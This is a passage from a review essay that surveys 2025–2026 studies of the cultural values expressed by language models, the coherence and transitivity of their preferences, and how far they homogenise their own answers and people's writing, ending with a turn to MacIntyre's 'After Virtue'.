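Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, replaced survey questions with everyday dilemmas about subjects like work, family and education. Each of the 2,182 dilemmas came with ten pieces of advice, one for each of the cultural regions in GLOBE, a study of 62 societies. The 17 models had to choose one piece of advice and explain why, without seeing the region labels.

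All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2% of the time, compared with the 10% that random choice would give. Germanic answers followed at 12.4%, then Sub-Saharan African ones at 11.5% and those from the English-speaking countries at 11.3%. Answers from Eastern Europe (5.6%) and the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) were chosen least often. The Nordic share ranged from 16.1% for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. The order of the answers made little difference.

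These models don't weight the regions equally, but they don't simply adopt Nordic values either. They chose other regions' answers four-fifths of the time, and even Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the Nordic answer in more than two-thirds of dilemmas. If the answers represent their regions well, the models' advice as a whole is not what any region would give. But a Swede might not always choose the Nordic answer either, and Rahman and Salam did not have people choose among the answers for comparison.

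An OpenAI model wrote the answers, and human reviewers checked that they were reasonable for each region. Some of the preference may therefore be for that model's portrayal of Nordic people, perhaps as especially considerate and fond of consensus. The dilemmas were also all in English. The result is better evidence of which advice models favor than of which society they resemble.

### American and Chinese models

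Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, found that language models' values differ according to where their developers work. They asked two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5) whether they agreed with 281 statements from Kialo, a debating website. On all six of Hofstede's dimensions, the differences between the two groups ran in the same direction as the differences between Americans and Chinese people. For example, the American models generally agreed with banning unpaid internships, and the Chinese models tended not to. If models absorbed an average of the world's values, where their developers work should make little difference.

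But this comparison used only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, so it can show the direction of a difference but exaggerates its size. Two groups that agree on 90 statements out of 100 will look like opposites if only the other 10 are analysed. The American models also answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, although the researchers report that switching languages changed the models' values little. The researchers also used all four models to help judge what each statement revealed about culture, though human reviewers checked a sample of these judgments.

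Other results don't fit this pattern well. Sukiennik and colleagues found that Chinese models imitated Americans better than American models did, and that both groups imitated Americans better than they imitated Chinese people. Rahman and Salam found that models from the same company tended to make similar choices, but country of origin mattered little. DeepSeek's choices were more like those of Anthropic's models, and Qwen's were more like those of Google's and OpenAI's. A developer's training methods may therefore matter more than its nationality, at least for advice about everyday life.

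### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 106, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer survey questions against invented backgrounds | Mostly outside the range of countries |
| Sukiennik and colleagues | 10, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V2.5 | Imitate an average person from each country | Near the middle of the scale |
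| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | 10 | Answer survey questions, with and without a country's perspective | Mostly neutral, closest to four rich countries |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen | Answer survey questions | A Western lean that varies by model |
| Rahman and Salam | 17, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Choose between ten pieces of advice | Nordic advice most popular |
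| Negru and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | Agree or disagree with debate statements | Differences between groups match those between countries |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they measure. A model can be neutral on most questions, more liberal than any country on a few, and closer to the Netherlands than to Nigeria overall. Researchers would describe this model differently depending on whether they looked at the middle of the scale, its distance from all countries or the country nearest to it.

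At least one conflict is harder to explain away. Zhang and colleagues found that most closed models resembled the rarest human type, which is most common in South America and Eastern Europe. Yet Rahman and Salam's models favored Eastern European advice least, and the countries closest to models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* were all outside both regions. Zhang and colleagues' human scores already look doubtful, so their type labels are probably the weakest part of this evidence.

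Prompts matter as well. When Sukiennik and colleagues asked a model to play an average Egyptian, they tested its information about Egypt and its ability to play a role, which may have little to do with the values it expresses by default. They also set the models to give their most likely answer, which would hide any mixture. Negru and colleagues asked for the models' own verdicts, but only after the models had set out arguments on both sides. Neither approach shows how a model would answer a user who simply asked for advice.

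The studies also disagree because they tested different models, many of which are old. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 and BLOOM date from 2024 or earlier, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced even their newest models in these studies. Zhang and colleagues report that successive generations have tended to become narrower and more distinct from people. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the two newest models in their main table, were closer to the human average than any of the GPT models and varied several times as much. Results for one company's older models may therefore not apply to the models people use now.

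## Evidence from consistency tests: whether a model's answers fit together

A model can match a country's answer to every survey question and still combine those answers in a way that nobody there does. Suppose half the people in a country are religious, and 60% of religious people and 40% of the others oppose immigration. Half the country then opposes immigration, and the correlation between being religious and opposing immigration is 0.2. A model that answers as a religious opponent of immigration in half its conversations and as a secular supporter in the rest gets both totals right. But its correlation is 1, and it leaves out the 40% of people who are religious supporters or secular opponents of immigration. A model that chooses each answer at random, with equal odds, also gets both totals right, but its correlation is 0. The correlations between a model's answers can therefore be too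 strong or too weak, and in most of the models that researchers have tested they are too strong.

### The self-correlation distance

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Jindřich Libovický designed a measure that catches both errors. Libovický asked four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, 143 questions from the World Values Survey. Each conversation covered the whole questionnaire and counted as one respondent. In some conversations the model answered only with numbers, and in others it wrote a justification before each number.

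The next step was to correlate the answers to each pair of questions, across people in the survey and across conversations for a model. With 143 questions, there are about 10,000 pairs. The self-correlation distance measures how much the two sets of correlations differ. It is 0 if every pair is related in the same way for the model as for people. A separate figure gives the overall strength of the correlations, whatever their pattern.

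| | Squared difference from US averages | Strength of correlations | Self-correlation distance from Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, number only | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3, with justification | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, with justification | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM, with justification | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
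| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5, with justification | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Between human populations | 0.009 to 0.069 | about 1.66 (people) | 0.64 to 0.95 |

On individual questions, Mistral with justifications came closest to the American averages. Its squared difference of 0.022 amounts to a typical gap of about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, similar to the gaps between Western countries. But its answers fit together very differently from Americans' answers. Its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while the largest distance between any two human populations was 0.95, between Americans and Iranians.

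Mistral's correlations were also much stronger than people's (2.80 against about 1.66), so one of its answers predicted the others better than a person's would. Randomly combined answers would have had correlations close to zero. Critics who expect an averaged model to hold unrelated opinions would not have predicted such strong correlations.

The paper's conclusion that all four models are more rigid than people goes too far. Correlations were clearly stronger than people's in four of the eight set-ups, about as strong in two, slightly weaker when Qwen wrote justifications, and much weaker when Llama gave only numbers. A large distance shows only that a model's correlations differ from people's, and Llama's differed partly because they were too weak.

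However, all eight distances were larger than any between human populations, which is evidence against these models being faithful mixtures of people. An ideal predictor answers as the same person throughout a conversation, so over many conversations it would reproduce the human correlations, but none of the four models did. Asking Qwen for justifications, though, cut the strength of its correlations from 3.33 to 1.52, so much of the rigidity depends on how researchers ask and may be weak evidence of the model's values.

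### Simulated Americans and the party line

Newer and larger models can be rigid too. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) had Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol answer American surveys as particular respondents, described by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The models' opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as real respondents' opinions. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in real respondents' answers. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but it took only one of the three surveys and answered all its questions in one go, which may have made its answers more alike.

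Real people are less orderly, as Converse found, and Bang and colleagues conclude that the models simulate a population of ideologues.

Averaging of a kind could produce this rigidity. Suppose party accounts for 10% of the variation in people's views on each of two issues, and the rest is personal and unrelated between the issues. The correlation between the issues is then 0.10. If a model makes people more like the typical member of their party, halving the spread of personal differences, the variance of those differences falls from 0.90 to 0.225. The correlation rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.225), or about 0.31. The simulated people seem about three times as consistent as real ones, though the gap between the parties is the same. Averaging a group's members removes their personal differences and keeps the views they share, so the typical member looks more coherent than the actual members do.

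The simulated members of each party varied less than real ones, as this explanation predicts. But the gap between the parties was also 1.4 to 2.2 times too large, and averaging within parties wouldn't widen it. Stereotypes, which are common in the text that models learn from, would both reduce the variation and widen the gap. Even if the explanation were right, the averaging would be within each party, whereas blending Democrats with Republicans would narrow the gap between them.

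Making answers more random, asking for diverse views and adding life stories are common remedies. These weakened the correlations, but the simulated people then contradicted themselves when asked again. On one survey, Qwen's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as reliable as real respondents who answered twice, ten days apart. Real people hold odd combinations of opinions fairly steadily over time. The researchers got better results by giving each simulated person lasting departures from the party line, though the errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people.

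### An average of 37 models

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran the most direct test of averaging. They used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about organisational change, work engagement and job performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and told them to answer as each one. A score from 0 to 1 combined five comparisons with the real answers, including the spread of answers to each question and the correlations between questions.

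The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.886 against the full sample. The best model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.814, and the worst scored 0.586. A simple statistical simulation that used no language model, only the answers of the other 163 employees, did about as well as the best model (0.824). Averaging all 37 models' answers for each person gave a score of 0.560, lower than any single model's.

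The average's low total score is not strong evidence that averages are incoherent. On correlations between questions, the average scored 0.752, slightly above the median model's 0.74, so its answers fit together about as well as a typical model's. It scored 0 on a comparison of how much attitudes toward change affect job performance through engagement. That comparison makes up a fifth of the total, and full marks on it would have raised the average's total to 0.76, above the median model's 0.71. The average also did poorly on the spread of answers, because averaging removes the differences between people.

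The study therefore shows that an average of many simulations is a poor substitute for a varied group of people, but not that blending traditions produces values that clash. All 37 models simulated the same Lithuanian employee, so the researchers averaged 37 attempts at one person's views of work, not the positions of different communities. The score also measures resemblance to a whole population, so a perfectly coherent person's answers, copied 100 times, would fail too.

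The individual models' answers were too orderly in the same way as the simulated Americans' answers. The researchers checked whether answers distinguished between qualities that the questionnaires treat as separate, such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. People's answers failed to separate 33% of the pairs, and the models' answers failed to separate 67% on average. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that a model reduces a detailed profile to a single trait, such as being hard-working, and bases every answer on it.

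But models' answers aren't too orderly on every subject. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten models answer World Values Survey questions as people from ten countries, then measured how much of the variation in answers a single shared set of views could explain. In 18 of 24 comparisons (12 subjects in two groups of countries), it explained more of the variation in the models' answers than in real people's. The exceptions included happiness and, more importantly here, ethical values, where it explained less for the models than for people in both groups of countries. Because the study pooled ten models, this could mean that answers about ethics differ from model to model, even if each model's own answers are consistent.

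### Choices that fit a utility function

Other researchers test whether a model's preferences are consistent with each other, without comparing them to the human pattern. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. A utility function described the choices well. The preferences were also transitive, and more so in larger models. Training may encourage transitivity, since reward models always give transitive rankings.

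In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit numbers to a fixed list of choices. If a model really prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers the improved A to A, and A to B, but B to the improved A, its preferences go in a circle.

They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, by changing one feature, such as the severity of a recession. Each model chose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. Each set of seven versions and one unrelated outcome counted as a test, which a model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. That gave 3,000 tests for each of 16 set-ups, most of which were models with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off.

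| | Passed | Picked the better of two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 74.3% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 58.6% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning off | 54.1% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 41.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3% | 95.8% |
| Average of all set-ups | 59.5% | 97.3% |

The models nearly always recognised the better version when shown two side by side, so the failures don't come from misunderstanding the order. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models. Size didn't help consistently, since the mid-sized Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both times.

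The pass rate is a harsh measure because a single stray choice out of 20 can make a comparison fail. Most of the reversals were probably small, since a curve that never falls explained, on average, about 93% of the variation in the models' choices. However, a model can also pass by making the same choice at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but only 58% of its comparisons showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest figure of any set-up. It may have passed often partly because improving an option made little difference to its choices.

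With reasoning on, the models in the study passed 89% of comparisons about life and species, but only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the contradictions of training text whose writers disagree. One would expect this pattern if blending communities made values incoherent. But the religion figure rests on a single outcome and its seven versions, the personal freedom figure on three outcomes, and the life and species figure on four, so an awkwardly worded version could account for much of the difference.

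Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, come closer to supporting Mazeika and colleagues. They made 20 models choose between pairs of questions and then answer the one they had chosen, so that each choice had a consequence. More capable models had circular preferences less often (a correlation of -0.67).

But some circles came from the order of the options rather than from values. Several models strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second. A model that always picks the first option will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if the pairs are presented in that order. Without the models that had the strongest order bias, the correlation weakened to -0.60, and in a similar experiment with work tasks it weakened to -0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues still count these circles as incoherence, which is reasonable for someone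 who has to rely on the model's choices. But the circles are irrelevant to the question of averaging, because a model trained on one community could have the same bias.

### Preferences that don't motivate

A consistent ranking might also have little connection to anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, began by confirming that models' rankings are consistent. They asked seven models to choose between policies and between saving different numbers of people or animals, described by nationality, religion or species. A utility function fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94.4% of the others on average, and never less than 88.9%.

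The researchers then offered the outcomes as prizes. The models wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Each model did the same task once for an outcome it ranked high and once for an outcome it ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without knowing about the prizes.

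| Comparison | How often the first version won | Clear effect, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize or unwanted prize | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urged to make an effort or not | 76.8% | 25 |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

Offering a prize the models preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their entries. The models could have written better, since they did when urged to, and the judges noticed the improvement. The models did respond to the prize's purpose. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries beat those written for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time.

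The rankings can still be coherent despite this result. A translator who cares more about pandas than about tax policy may translate equally well for either cause, and companies presumably want a chatbot to behave that way. But the result weakens the claim that a utility function shows what a model wants. If the ranking has no influence on how hard a model works, it may only summarize how the model answers one kind of question. Its consistency would then be little evidence that a person could live by the model's values.

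### Declared and enacted values

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared what models say they value with the choices they make in everyday dilemmas. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each Schwartz value. Ten models chose among these actions, four at a time, and also filled in a standard values questionnaire. Forty-seven Americans who passed the study's attention checks did both tasks too, but saw far fewer dilemmas.

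Declared and enacted values matched poorly, with a correlation of 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Because people did only slightly better, the result is a weak reason to call the models hypocritical. The method may also explain part of the mismatch. Someone can sincerely rank universalism near the top on a questionnaire and still rarely choose it in dilemmas about savings accounts and difficult managers, where another action is more useful.

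In the dilemmas, the models' average choices correlated 0.99 with the average choices of the 47 people, whereas two individual people could have almost opposite priorities. This is some of the best evidence that models give the average person's answers, at least for Americans with everyday problems. But the correlation could also arise if the actions that GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 suggested for some values were better advice, so that both people and models chose them more often. Under either explanation, the models matched the human average closely without having a larger gap than people do between their stated values and their choices.

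Four models could also match actions to values, and were right 88.7% of the time when told to pick the action for a named value. They did somewhat worse when told to act as a person who held that value, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy falling by up to 6.6 points. So at least some of the inconsistency in role-playing studies comes from the role-playing itself.

### Tracing a failure to averaging

These tests measure different things, and each has a rival explanation that doesn't involve averaging.

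| Test | Sense of coherence | Other possible causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations between survey answers | Fit between values | Form of the question, stereotypes, role-playing |
| Counting circular choices | Transitivity | Habit of choosing the first or second option |
| Improving one option step by step | Transitivity, extended to new options | Stray choices, awkward wording |
| Offering preferred outcomes as prizes | None of the three, since it tests influence on effort | Training to work equally well for any cause |
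| Comparing declared and enacted values | None of the three, since it tests words against choices | Questionnaire and dilemmas that call for different values |

To show that averaging makes a model's answers inconsistent, researchers would need to train one copy of the model on a single community's judgments and another on several communities' judgments, then give both the same tests. None of these studies did that. Williams and colleagues came closest. Their small models failed to reproduce the way people's answers go together, even after further training on posts from a single demographic group. Mixing groups in that further training can't explain the failure, but the original model had already learned from many groups' text.

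The table does not cover logical consistency, although voting theory gives its clearest warning about that kind of consistency. A model could have human-like correlations and perfectly transitive preferences and still accept three statements that cannot all be true. A direct test would present the invented region's three statements about obedience and arranged marriage to a model in separate conversations and check whether it gives the majority's contradictory answers. People also contradict themselves, so researchers would have to ask members of real traditions the same questions and measure how much more often the model contradicts itself than they do.

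## Evidence on sameness: whether models narrow what is said

Researchers use "homogenization" for three things. A model may give nearly the same answer each time someone asks. Different models may give similar answers, so that switching from one company's chatbot to another's changes little. And people who use models may grow more alike in how they write or what they value. These don't always occur together. Suppose every Hill person consulted a model that always recommended family care, and every River person consulted one that always recommended the care tax. Each model would give the same answer every time, but the two models' answers would differ, and the communities would stay as different as before.

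There is good evidence that models repeat themselves and often agree with each other, at least on simple questions, but much weaker evidence that people's values are converging.

### Similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind*

The best-known study of sameness, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), tested more than 70 models on 100 requests with no single right answer. The requests came from real conversations with chatbots, and each model answered each request 50 times, using settings that let the answers vary. Another program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The study measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

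In one study, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, while randomly paired answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. In the study's main example, 25 models wrote 1,250 metaphors about time, which seemed to fall into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

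Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the models' time metaphors were repetitive but did not form two clusters. They obtained 2,150 of the original project's time metaphors, from 43 models, and had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%, fewer than thieves (4.5%). The rest used a long list of rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried with newer models.

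Their objection to the similarity scores matters more. Answers to different requests have different subjects and formats, so almost any two answers to the same request will look alike by comparison. A fairer baseline is pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The share of these pairs scoring above 0.8 was 20% when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 32% when a clustering algorithm did. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so some real sameness remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) adds the objection that such scores respond to text length.

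Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may partly be reproducing a human habit.

### The one-word census

Counting single words avoids the problems with similarity scores. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees, tools and virtues, and also to "pick a word". Most models answered each prompt eight times. On 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

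Models that avoided the favourite answer tended to agree on the runner-up. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Asking for something unusual didn't add much variety either. When asked for an unusual fruit, 44 of the models named durian 44% of the time.

For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with those of American students in an older study. The students had listed as many examples as they could, but Parikh counted only each student's first answer.

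| Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oak, as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Doctor, as an occupation | 32% | 33% |
| Orange, as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, as a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| United States, as a country | 0.2% | 66% |
| Average for the top answer in each category | 69% | 36% |

The tasks weren't identical, and the students, who took part around 2004, were a narrow group. But a broader group would probably have given more varied answers, making the models look even more uniform by comparison.

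The models' favourite answers often differed from people's. When Parikh gave each model one vote, models and people shared a top answer in only 5 of 14 categories. The models' top answer was the candidate word that appears most often in text on only 14 of the 96 prompts, so they weren't simply repeating the most common word.

Models also differ in how conventional their answers are. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most conventional answers and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models have tended to be more conventional than their predecessors, but several recent Claude models have been less conventional. For example, when asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said gouda eight times out of eight.

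Parikh's result for virtues may be his most relevant to values. The most common answer, "honesty", had only a 23% share, the lowest he reports for the top answer in any category. Models that nearly all name the same tree may therefore agree much less about morality, though a one-word answer is weak evidence of how a model would settle a moral dilemma.

### Where the sameness comes from

Between pretraining and learning from people's choices, developers usually train a model on example requests with good answers. This stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to respond like an assistant. In the open models that researchers have examined stage by stage, much of the narrowing appears here, before any reward model is used to combine people's choices.

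Parikh measured how often versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, gave the answer most common among the 105 models. The share was 23% after pretraining, 54% after supervised fine-tuning, and 57% to 58% after the later stages. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But when Parikh compared the probabilities the pretrained version gave to the leading answers for each prompt, the other models' most common answer already ranked first 68% of the time, against 17% by chance. Fine-tuning left this figure unchanged but made that answer more likely.

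In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tried to give a model new favourite metaphors. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, then asked it for metaphors about five other topics, including time and hope. It had a clear preference for most topics, even though the fine-tuning examples contained none of the comparisons it preferred. Adding one example of its favourite comparison for each topic raised the favourites' shares to between 48% and 92%. Adding one implausible comparison per topic, such as "time is a sandwich", had no such effect, and the model still wrote about rivers. It learned the implausible time metaphor only after about five to seven exposures.

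They could also make pretrained models repetitive without further training. When Llama 3.1 was given a plain sentence to complete, it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the text began "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of its metaphors were about rivers. With the same opening, thieves appeared in 85% of OLMo 3's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3's, so a model's output can be repetitive and still differ from that of other models.

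This fits the account of pretraining as a mixture, in which the cheerful opening is a clue about who is writing. On this reading, fine-tuning narrows what a model writes partly by making it write as one character, the helpful assistant, instead of as the many people who wrote its training text. This is closer to choosing one source than to averaging them all.

Fine-tuning can also add favourite words. The pretrained OLMo model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned version picked it 14% of the time. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million training examples. Some of these included a made-up random-word tool, which returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. Later training stages then cut its share to 2%.

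How much variety a model loses also depends on the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three versions of Olmo 3 and found that the same training method affected variety differently depending on the data the developers had used earlier. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can increase or decrease a model's variety, bringing it closer to that of the target data.

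Learning from people's choices can narrow a model further. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites a finding that this training can amplify dominant preferences. One would expect this when a small penalty lets the Borda winner take nearly all the probability. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer, and found that reward models matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. If a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, it will train a language model to favor that answer even though people don't. This may matter more for moral questions than for trees, because annotators have more to disagree about.

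### Writers in India, Japan and the United States

People can also pick up a model's style. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Indians who saw them wrote more like Americans, and some described their own food and festivals as an outsider would.

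Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, ran a similar test with two opposite styles of AI draft. Full-time employees, 86 Japanese and 89 American, each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language: one without help, one with a direct AI draft, and one with a deferential AI draft full of apologies. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and deference, such as apologies and polite forms of request.

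| | Change with the direct draft, in markers per 100 words | Change with the deferential draft, in markers per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | -3.70 | +0.23 |
| American writers | -0.53 | +4.90 |

Drafts that clashed with a group's usual style changed its emails about 9 to 16 times as much as drafts that matched it. Copying alone would produce nearly the same result. On average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, and people who submit a draft almost unchanged will move further from their usual style when the draft is unlike it. The researchers had also picked the drafts that differed most in style. The experiment shows that people will send an email in a style unlike their own, but not that they have come to prefer that style.

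It also gives two reasons to doubt that this influence will make everyone alike. The Japanese and American emails written without AI still differed clearly after several years of widespread chatbot use. The models also wrote more deferential drafts when the researchers prompted them in Japanese, so in ordinary use they may preserve some of the difference.

### Conversations and values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested how discussing a dilemma with a model affects people's values themselves. In the study, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas, each setting someone's own interests against duties to others. After each dilemma, they filled in part of a Schwartz values questionnaire. Before writing about the second, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything.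 The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary instead.

All three models moved people in the same direction. People who had a conversation with a model gave personal goals more weight relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, mostly because they rated values such as achievement and power higher. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

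People's values can shift in the same direction without becoming more alike. If three people score 2, 3 and 5 on some value and each gains 0.4 points, they differ as much as before. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's rankings of values, or their written advice, became more similar, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest effect. By the third dilemma, the people who had talked to a model did differ less from one another in how sharply they put some values above others, but there was no detectable narrowing in which values they put first.

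### The favourite answer and the average

A model can narrow its answers to a favourite without averaging. If it always names an oak when asked for a tree, it hasn't averaged oaks and palms, because trees have no mean. Ratings do have a mean, but it can be far from the most common answer. Americans' ratings of homosexuality, for example, have a mean between 6 and 7, but the most common answer is 10. Researchers have found low spread in some models' survey answers, but this isn't evidence of averaging, because a model would show low spread whether it always gave the mean or always gave the most common answer.

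A narrow set of values can also be coherent. The Hill people's profile is as narrow as possible, with one answer to each question, and its parts fit together. A model may lose this coherence if it settles on an answer to each question separately, because it may then end up with the item-by-item majority. A model that has settled on one character might avoid this if the character's views fit together. The studies of sameness can't distinguish these cases because they examine one request at a time.

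### A loop from models to communities

Perhaps no community today holds a composite of many cultures' values, but one could come to hold it by learning from models. Suppose everyone in the region consults the same chatbot, which has learned the majority view on each question. Hill people hear that children needn't stay at home, River people hear that the care tax is unjust, and Coast people hear that they owe their neighbours nothing. If each group eventually agrees, all 100 people will hold a combination of values that nobody held before. Even if everyone accepted these values, they wouldn't be coherent, because they would still leave the old with no one to look after them.

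*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models favour common ways of writing and thinking, people absorb them, and what people write then reinforces the pattern. Later models may also learn from that writing.

The evidence for the whole loop is weak, although parts of the loop are well supported. Models agree with one another on simple questions, and people adopt the models' wording. Sourati and colleagues also cite declining variety in style on Reddit and in scientific writing, but such trends can have other causes, and a change in style needn't mean a change in values.

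The evidence is weakest for lasting changes in values. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had faded by the next task, though nobody knows what years of daily conversations would do. They cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot changed people's moral judgments for two weeks, but the experimenters had told the chatbot to persuade, and neutral chats had no effect.

It is also uncertain how model-written text affects the models trained on it. DeepSeek trained one version of its V3 model partly on another model's output, and that version gave eight identical answers to each of 35 of Parikh's 96 prompts. A later version, V3.2, also had model-written text in its training history but gave eight identical answers to only 7 of the prompts, so learning from models' output doesn't always make a model more repetitive.

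Other feedback loops could keep people's values from converging. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a simulation in which a user came to trust an assistant that closely matched the user's values, and the assistant's influence then held the user to past preferences. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) argues that models can diverge if people choose between them along political lines and developers train each model on its own users' feedback. The result might be several composite value systems, each with its own community.

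## Evidence from history: mixed traditions that failed and mixed traditions that lasted

Communities were mixing their neighbours' values with their own long before anyone could pick up a composite value system from a chatbot. Some of these mixtures disappeared with their founders, while others have lasted for centuries. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the best-known case that moral fragments from different sources don't work together. But one of the thinkers he most admired combined different traditions, which complicates a simple reading of his argument.

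### MacIntyre's fragments

MacIntyre opens *After Virtue* (1981) with an imaginary disaster, in a passage that First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* quotes at length. An angry public burns down laboratories and lynches physicists. Generations later, people try to revive science from half-chapters and charred pages. Children learn bits of the periodic table by heart, and adults debate relativity and phlogiston without knowing much about either. Almost nobody realises that what they are doing isn't science. MacIntyre thinks the moral language of modern societies is in the same state.

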